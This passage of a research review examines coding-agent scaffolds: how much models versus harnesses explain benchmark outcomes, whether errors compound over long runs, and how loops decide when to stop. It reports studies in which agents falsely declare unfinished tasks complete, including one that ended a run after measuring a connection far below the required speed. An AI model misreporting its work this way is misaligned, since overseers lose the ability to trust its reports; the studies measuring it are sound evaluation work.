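Dan and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three coding scaffolds on all 642 of their tasks. They then analyzed the variance in individual outcomes, solved or failed, instead of average scores. Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% was variation from attempt to attempt, but it may also include the effect of some models or scaffolds being suited to particular tasks, because each combination had only one counted attempt per task.

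Setting aside the tasks and the remainder makes the two grids easier to compare:

| Share of the variation due to | 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 642 SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 80% |
| Scaffold | 88% | 9% |
| Interaction | 9% | 11% |

A ceiling effect may have hidden some differences between scaffolds in the larger grid, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95.6% of the tasks in every scaffold. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

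Liu and Han compared the effects of swapping the harness or the model directly with noise by also repeating unchanged runs. On the 45 hard tasks, reruns and harness swaps each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, while model swaps changed 26%. The agents' choice of files to edit followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74. No harness led consistently across the seven models they tested.

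They also changed Claude Code while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the model. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, and using a year-old release of Claude Code each left the result within one task of the normal runs.

METR reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 on its own longer tasks. It repeatedly drew random samples of the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with the plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with METR's Triframe in 14.5% of samples. Triframe has several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check in on the work, so a fully automated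 test may understate their performance.

Token use varies much more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks. Only the largest difference in pass rates was distinguishable from zero.

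Together, these studies are good evidence that one competent coding scaffold is usually about as good as another, but they cannot rule out small differences. Liu and Han calculate that a single run on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 445 tasks.

### Large swings and their causes

The largest difference in scores came from how the model had to submit its changes. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, connected a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw to SWE-bench tasks in two ways. With a bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists the lines to add and remove. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch. The same model, GLM 5.1, solved 19.3% of tasks with the bare adapter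 and 71.2% with the full one. An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.

With the bare adapter, the scoring software could not apply 69.1% of the patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. Of the patches it could apply, about 62% solved the task. Most of the 52-point gap therefore reflects whether the agent could submit a patch in a usable format.

Success also varied among working harnesses, so a broken connection does not explain everything. Zheng and colleagues compared seven of them with three models, using three runs of 350 tasks for each combination. The gap between the best and worst harness was about 10 points for two models and 24 for the third. Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last with all three models, which is hard to attribute to noise. GenericAgent also used the fewest tokens with every model, which partly offsets its lower success.

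#### Scaffolds made for one benchmark

The score swings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, mostly come from comparing a scaffold made for one benchmark with a general one. Zhang and colleagues report that on the leaderboard's 50-task *SWE-bench Verified Mini* table, GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent, which has special commands for editing code, and 12% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points.

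Most of these scores come from single runs, but a 34-point drop is 17 of 50 tasks, far more than reruns normally change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialized scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 such comparisons on this benchmark and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research from its code.

Connections may have contributed here too. OpenAI's o3 solved 46% of the 50 tasks in one scaffold and none in the other, which looks more like a fault in submitting answers than an inability to fix bugs. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. They also found that a specialized customer-service scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, an advantage that belongs to neither the model nor the loop, and excluded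 its results.

#### Different tools and missing reasoning

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on general assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. He compared a baseline ReAct loop with one alternative that had a planner, an actor and a rater, and another that wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs hit by a fault in Anthropic's API, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures.

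The ReAct loop also used different tools, with a web browser in place of the other two scaffolds' search tool and text editor, so the 28 points reflect both tools and structure. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure. Opus gained about equally from both, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse on the easier level when it had to write the whole plan first, scoring 22.6%. Structure can therefore matter on its own, at least for a weaker model.

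Starace had also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A scaffold that asks for a plan may have restored some of that reasoning. Liu and Han found that turning off reasoning in a small Qwen model lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, while its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose slightly. If this holds more widely, scaffolds matter more in experiments without reasoning than in ordinary use.

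#### A poor match between model and scaffold

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the scaffold's effect on scores depended strongly on the model. They used CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected set of 39 research-reproduction tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold made for the benchmark, and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent therefore can't be attributed to the model or the scaffold alone.

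GPT-5.4 evidently could do nearly all of these tasks, but the transcripts suggest that the CORE-Agent scaffold led it to use worse methods. In CORE-Agent, it took its answer from a picture of a graph in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually read the number from the program's text output. Across the models, CORE-Agent also led to more rewriting of code that would not run. Attempts that rewrote the code from scratch succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 95% for attempts that repaired the original.

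This fits the third view in one respect, since the model had the ability whichever scaffold it was in. But a model's score in a single scaffold can badly understate that ability. Testing GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have shown it failing half the tasks.

### Similar models and dissimilar scaffolds

The two grids with opposite results used different selections of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard, which almost guarantees a small variance between models. They also designed their harnesses to provide different amounts of support. The three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were all finished coding tools, while its models differed more in skill. A variance share depends on which models and scaffolds are sampled, so adding one very weak model or one broken scaffold would change it.

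Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They limit their claim to long tasks and to models of comparable ability, and say that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal. Within those limits, someone choosing between leading models may gain more by improving the scaffold, but the claim does not show that a good scaffold can replace a good model.

Public leaderboards contain a wider mix of models and scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fitted separate model and scaffold effects to SWE-bench entries and found that model effects spanned 47.9 points and scaffold effects 37.6. Resubmitting the same model in the same scaffold moved the score by a median of 5.4 points. In one case, three such submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that the scaffold had changed between submissions. Small tests are noisier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent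 Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on 15 tasks, a change of scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 (four tasks), with single-run noise of 0.133 (two tasks).

How much the choice of scaffold changes the ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank models, on a scale where 1 means consistent rankings. It estimated 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

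If the ability is in the model, better models should depend less on the harness. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found this tendency in *Harness-Bench*, where they ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation $-0.76$). For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose, where it sometimes chose unsuitable tools or failed to resume work after an error.

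The tendency has exceptions. Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished work, but the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still varied by nine percentage points between harnesses. In the GAIA study, Opus 4.7 was the most capable of the three Claude models and had the largest gap on the harder level. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds have become more elaborate as models have improved, and that no model can recover information that its harness leaves out of its input. Better models seem to need less guidance on how to work, but they still need access to tools and to their own earlier results.

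The scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games fit this distinction. In the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 55 points, without any strategy written by researchers. Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves added another 36 points, because training cannot give a model access to reasoning that the harness has deleted.

### The loop that every scaffold shares

All the scaffolds in these experiments call the model repeatedly. In the decomposition, anything they all share is part of $\mu$, the overall average, and adds nothing to the variance. A scaffold share of 0.3% therefore means that swapping one working loop for another makes little difference. The share would be just as small if removing the loop reduced every score to zero.

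The same limit applies to large effects. The 88% in the grid by Zhang and colleagues comes from adding compression, retries and checks to an existing loop, so it is evidence that those additions help but cannot show what the decision to continue contributes.

None of these scaffold comparisons includes the conditions that would test the loop itself, such as one long call or a preset number of calls.

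An accidental result in Liu and Han's experiment suggests what such a test might find. On a set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The model's responses sometimes reached their length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue in the 52 attempts where this happened. OpenCode did not, so 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Those failures equal about 7 points, so they could account for most of the gap.

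Here the harness's decision to continue probably affected the result, but a longer call could provide some of the same benefit. Liu and Han reran OpenCode on 73 tasks where a response had ended at the limit, twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance.

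## Whether errors build up or get corrected over many turns

On every extra call, an agent can fix earlier mistakes but can also make new ones. If it makes mistakes faster than it fixes them, a longer run gives a worse result.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2023 talk that errors must build up. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the model produces each token from the ones before it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a simple form of the argument. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

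The same formula implies that a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. The chance of success falls to one half after $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The more accurate model would score less than one percentage point higher on a one-step test, but it can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

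The argument assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout the run and that a single error ruins the task. The assumption about single errors is the weaker one, since a coding agent that breaks a test and then repairs it has lost only time. Suppose that at each step a correct run goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent repairs a faulty one with probability $c$. Eventually as many runs recover as go wrong at each step, and the share of runs in a correct state settles at

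$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

With $e$ at 1% and no repairs, this share is zero, as LeCun's argument implies. If the agent repairs a fault with probability $c$ = 10% per step, the share settles at 91%. The dispute is therefore about how large $c$ is in real agents and whether $c$ and $e$ change as a run gets longer.

### Ord's half-life model and later data

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding idea to METR's results. In his model an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

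$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The model also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

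Ord drew these curves over METR's charts for six agents. By eye, they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter. The human results did not fit a constant hazard. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they achieved more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the chart combined results from people of different ability.

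Later analysis of the same kind of data went against the constant hazard. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant, and when $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, Ord accepted this result and withdrew the earlier hypothesis.

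Lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.6 matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's 50% horizon. If that horizon is one hour, the predicted success rate on ten-hour tasks rises from 0.1% to about 6%, but the 99% horizon falls from 52 seconds to 3. The data are not enough to determine which predictions are right at these extremes. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, yet Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is 20 times as long on METR's curve.

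### Why success curves cannot show correction

Hamilton took the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent completes 38% of two-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict 15% at four hours, but the agent completes 25%, because nearly all its remaining successes are on easy tasks. The overall hazard falls even though the agent hasn't corrected any errors.

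Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A better fit to the curve would not show which of these occurs.

Running each task several times helps because it shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. When he compared only runs from different batches, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data. This result is fragile, because no leading model showed a clear rise among the newer tasks whose lengths METR had timed rather than estimated.

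Zhao's calculation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. He tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of either 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 steps were the same in both. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. For the larger gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

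Much of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, before the model has made any mistakes. Success rates recorded only at the end of a task usually don't show whether failures came from this initial difficulty or from errors that built up along the way.

### How voting reduces errors

Voting is a form of correction whose effect is easy to calculate. A scaffold sends the model the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by $k$ votes. Suppose only two answers are possible and each vote is correct with probability $p$.

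Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $j$ wrong votes, it contains $j+k$ correct ones, so its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever the value of $j$. The same ratio must therefore hold between the total chances of a correct and a wrong result. One answer eventually wins, so these chances add up to 1, which gives

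$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, the error rate per step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. A run of 1,000 steps then succeeds 99.9% of the time instead of 0.004%, using about three calls per step. A run of a million steps would succeed only 36% of the time, but raising $k$ to 4 increases this to 99%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

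The formula applies only if the steps can be separated and the answers to each one compared. If each vote covered 1,000 steps, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and matching answers would take a very long time to appear.

The errors must also be independent. If a model makes the same mistake on a particular step more than half the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

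### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. When earlier researchers asked reasoning models for the whole list of moves, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

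In the new system, each call received the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The scaffold discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because confused reasoning often caused both problems. For each move, it sampled answers until one led by three votes. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, the system made every move correctly.

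The errors were close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times. But step 10,241 of the full task needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. If that misreading had been more common than the correct reading, it would have won the vote and the whole run would have failed.

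People supplied most of the method. The prompt contained a complete procedure that fixed every move in advance: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not move it. People also chose the size of a step, the format for the position, the grounds for discarding an answer and the total number of moves. The model's contribution was to apply a simple rule reliably, which a short conventional program could also do.

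Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They also report that models usually suggest the same procedure when nobody gives them one, so the rule could have come from a model instead of a person. But people chose to divide the task into single moves, and that division made the voting work.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, agents did more to break the problems into parts themselves. Some proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is better evidence that a model can work out how to break down a problem. But people still wrote the splitting procedure and limited its depth, and there are well-known ways to break down multiplication.

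The million-step run is also weaker evidence for open-ended loops than its length suggests, because its main loop ran a preset number of times, once for each move. Only the voting continued until a condition was met, and the same votes would have given a perfect solution under the simpler rule that the first answer to reach three votes wins.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Each call in the Hanoi system started without the transcript of earlier calls. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same one-move-at-a-time method as a baseline, describes this as a way to keep errors from accumulating in the context. An ordinary tool loop, however, resends the transcript, including all earlier mistakes.

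Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of those mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. This requires no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption that $p$ is constant.

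To test whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, correct history well, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

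Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which the models could ignore because all the words they had to add up were still in the transcript. An agent that has to build on its own earlier code or notes cannot ignore that work as easily.

Other remedies had mixed results. Dropping old turns from the context helped. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals used up the context window sooner, and some made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Majority voting on each turn improved Gemma3 12B only slightly, much less than written reasoning did with the same number of tokens. Voting works best when the attempts fail in different ways, but here every attempt started from the same flawed history.

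Later work gives less reason to think that reasoning solves the problem. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to a question into the conversation and then asked the same question again. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Gemini was using built-in reasoning, though with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Performance fell further as the wrong answer appeared more often.

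This test is harsher than most agent work because nothing in the conversation indicated that the earlier answer was wrong, whereas a coding agent usually sees a failed test or an error message. The model could also simply copy the earlier answer, unlike in the test by Sinha and colleagues. When Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with deliberate errors, the models did 43–60% better in such conditions than after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the weakness comes at least partly from training.

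*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that both reasoning and ordinary models were less accurate after earlier mistakes in the same answer, though the drop was smaller in code. It compared answers with more and fewer naturally occurring errors instead of inserting errors, so difficult questions may have caused both the early and later mistakes. *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models removed very few of their own errors by reflecting on them.

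These results suggest that correction is weak without outside evidence. They do not rule out strong correction in a loop with tests, such as the gravitational-wave run in *EdgeBench*, where most attempts did not help but the agent could discard them.

### Repeated actions, lost information and drift

Some failures arise because an agent works over many turns. The easiest to measure is repetition, in which the agent makes the same tool call again and gets the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent counting groups of online servers on a grid. The agent searches for an unvisited server, finds one, and repeats the search without marking that server as visited, so it gets the same coordinates again.

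Models repeat themselves far more often when they lose information from their history. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history. The figure rose to 57.3% when the scaffold summarized older material after the history passed 4,096 tokens. Chen and colleagues then took 300 shortened histories and removed the record of the latest completed call from a copy of each. The model immediately repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

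However, keeping a record does not always stop a model from repeating calls. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated, word for word, a call that was still in its context. When duplicate calls were blocked, the model still requested one in 71.3% of tasks.

DeLoop trains the model on its own repetitions. Whenever the model repeats a call, DeLoop treats that call as a bad example and the first new action that follows as a good one, then trains the model to make the good action more likely in the same situation. The training doesn't use information about whether the agent completed the task.

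After this training, the share of tasks with a repeated call fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, a difference of two or three tasks in 300. Before training, runs with repetition had failed 85% of the time and runs without it 68%, which might have suggested a larger gain. Repetition seems to have been mostly a symptom in this small model. An agent that does not know how to proceed is likely both to repeat itself and to fail, and stopping the repetition does not teach it how to proceed.

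The average run also shortened, from 15 steps before training to fewer than five after. Only about four of the original 15 steps were repeated calls, so the trained model must also have taken fewer new actions. Shorter runs offer fewer chances to repeat a call, which may explain part of the fall in repetition. The training saved money by cutting the tokens used per task by about half, but it did not make the agent much more capable.

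Larger models did benefit. For Qwen3-32B, repetition fell from 38.5% to 12.9% of tasks, and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Perhaps a stronger model can find a useful next step once it stops repeating the last one. If so, a scaffold that only detects repetition and calls the model again would help strong models more than weak ones.

Drift is harder to count. An agent drifts when each step follows plausibly from the one before, but the work gradually stops serving the original task. In one failed run that Sinha and colleagues examined, an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, wrote an early note that left out which objects it had already visited. Later notes followed the same pattern, and the agent lost track of the search. In an online shopping task, another agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

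Errors caused by earlier errors were involved in an estimated 20% or so of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping tasks and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates come from classifying only failed runs, by hand, so they do not measure how often agents made similar mistakes and recovered.

Starting again from a correct intermediate state can prevent some of this. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This supports Dex's explanation that Ralph works because each small piece of work gets a fresh context. But Zhao supplied the correct value, whereas each new Ralph session starts from whatever the last one saved, including mistakes that the tests missed.

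### Measuring correction on ordinary tasks

To find out whether agents correct errors faster than they make them, researchers would have to check runs before they end. They could take software tasks that need hundreds of steps and write hidden tests for each requirement. The scaffold would save the files at fixed points and run these tests without showing the agent the results, similar to how *EdgeBench* already scores runs regularly. A requirement that passes at one point and fails at the next would count towards $e$, and one that failed and passes again would count towards $c$. Plotting both against the number of steps would show whether agents get better or worse at repair as a run goes on.

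An agent may make most of its natural mistakes on the parts of a task it finds hardest, so they are not a fair sample. Researchers could instead copy a run at a checkpoint, insert a realistic bug into one copy, and continue both copies many times. If the runs with the bug catch up with the runs without it, the agent corrects errors faster than they spread, but not if the gap persists or widens. Repeating the experiment with the agent's own tests switched off would measure how much of the correction depends on outside evidence.

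Measuring the effect of length requires a separate comparison, in which a short task and a long one begin with the same work. Zhao points out that much of this would take little extra work, since benchmarks that already run each task several times could record whether a run is still correct at a fixed point partway through.

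## Who decides when to stop, and on what evidence

An agent that repairs its own mistakes still needs something to end the run at the right moment. Whatever makes that decision acts as a classifier that labels the work finished or unfinished after each output. It can err by stopping while the work is unfinished, or by continuing when further work is useless because the task is complete or the agent will never complete it.

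Checking whether work is already finished is often easy, but no decider can always predict correctly whether an unfinished run will ever finish, because that is, in general, the halting problem.

### What the two errors cost

Suppose a decider checks unfinished work 50 times before a task is complete, and each time wrongly stops the run with probability $a$. After the task is complete, it wrongly continues with probability $b$ at each check. The chance of stopping too early is

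$$1-(1-a)^{50}$$

and a run that reaches the end wastes $b/(1-b)$ turns on average. Suppose also that an early stop costs \$30, mostly for the time of the person who has to notice it and restart the work, and that a wasted turn costs \$1.

| Decider | $a$ | $b$ | Chance of stopping early | Turns wasted after finishing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to stop | 2% | 50% | 64% | 1 | \$19 |
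| Slow to stop | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | \$10 |

Once the task is complete, the slow decider wrongly continues nine times out of ten, yet it costs about half as much as the quick decider. This is because an early stop ends the run, while a wasted turn is followed by another check. If an early stop cost only \$5, the quick decider would be cheaper, at about \$4 compared with \$9 for the slow one.

This calculation leaves out the risk that an extra turn breaks finished work. A scaffold can guard against that by keeping the best version so far, if it has a way to determine which version is best.

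### Five kinds of decider

| Decider | Evidence | How it stops too early | How it continues uselessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Whatever is in its context | It declares unfinished work complete | It keeps polishing, or waits for a confirmation |
| A fixed budget | A count of turns, tokens or hours | The task needed more | The task needed less |
| A stall detector | Whether recent turns changed anything | A breakthrough was still to come | Trivial edits look like progress |
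| An outside test | The result of running the work | The tests miss a fault | A faulty test rejects correct work |
| A second model | The transcript or the product | It excuses real faults | It keeps finding minor ones |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using five independent stopping conditions: a verifier confirms that the goal has been met, the loop reaches a step limit (typically 20 to 50), the budget runs out, the last few steps changed nothing, or the agent hits an obstacle that retrying cannot remove, such as a missing password. The guide counts only the first as success.

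A cap on iterations matters because a loop's other stopping conditions may never be met. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes loops that call models and tools endlessly because no effective limit applies to the path that feeds output back as input. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, warns users that disabling its iteration limit can cause such endless loops.

Stall detectors are harder to set. A simple one stops the run if the last three outputs or versions of the files are identical. Another tracks whether the edits are shrinking towards nothing. Both catch an agent that is repeating itself, but a detector that watches the score can stop a run during a temporary plateau. In the gravitational-wave run, about 12% of submissions noticeably improved the best score. If those improvements had come at random, there would have been a 28% chance of finding none in any given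 ten submissions, so a rule that stopped after ten submissions in a row without one would almost certainly have ended the run early. According to *EdgeBench*, the agent raised its total from 59.7 to 66.9 between hours 5 and 11.5, mostly by correcting the signal from one gravitational-wave detector.

### How well models judge their own progress

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that when models tried to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, their answers could get worse. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) cites this result as a reason to give every loop an external check. But the result comes from 2023 models, and correcting an answer is harder than reporting whether a job is done.

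*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested the easier skill in recent models, using a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of a telecom company. The model had to end every message with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated environment before reading the model's answer.

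GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, which returned no reasoning tokens in this test, tagged the task's stage correctly at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but no more than 12% of the time in the middle of a task. Most of their mid-task errors named a stage the task had already passed, which would cause needless work. But for the five models that did worst mid-task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete. In a separate run without a simulated customer, an agent measured a connection at 27.5 megabits per second when the task required at least 200, then called the function that ends the run.

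GPT-6 Astra made the opposite kind of error. It was correct at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 48% of the 135 where the task was complete, and every wrong tag at those 135 named an earlier stage. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because models with this pattern usually did not mark a task complete until the customer seemed to confirm that the problem was solved. Astra also wrapped its replies in JSON, a data format, and these figures were calculated after removing the wrapper. A strict program would have read none of its tags, so a loop that depended on them would have failed regardless of the model's judgement.

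Premature claims of completion can return when circumstances change. In a set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to finished. A model might reasonably have meant that its own part was over, but it had no tag for saying so.

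The form of the stop signal also matters. In another experiment with 12 scenarios, a loop that relied on the model's progress marker to decide when to stop completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than one that ended when the model stopped requesting tools. Of the marker runs, 22.7% ended because the model left out the marker, and only 1.6% ended because it falsely claimed to be finished. The marker runs also included extra instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

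### Three ways to keep an agent working

A scaffold can take the decision away from the model by refusing to let it stop. *EdgeBench* compared three ways of doing this on 14 tasks, with 12 hours for each run:

- The standard scaffold keeps one session going. A hook blocks the agent's attempts to quit, and the scaffold resumes the session after a crash.
- Goal mode adds a written goal, which the agent sets at the start and may mark complete only after validating the work.
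- The Ralph loop starts up to 100 fresh sessions of at most two hours each. Every session reads and updates a progress file, and the scaffold adds the judge's feedback to that file.

These are the averages, with five tasks on which the settings differed widely:

| Score out of 100 | GPT-5.5 standard | GPT-5.5 goal | GPT-5.5 Ralph | GPT-5.4 standard | GPT-5.4 goal | GPT-5.4 Ralph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
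| Average of 14 tasks | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| Writing advertising copy | 77.0 | 88.3 | 97.3 | 65.7 | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 38.5 | 32.8 | 62.2 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 23.2 |
| Compiler for a new language | 72.4 | 70.6 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 51.2 |
| Restructuring a web backend | 62.5 | 62.5 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| Symbolic integration | 44.0 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 37.2 |

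For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold hardly affected the average score. Ralph beat the standard scaffold on nine tasks and lost on five, by margins of up to about 20 points either way. Because the margins varied so much, Ralph's average gain of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 4 points.

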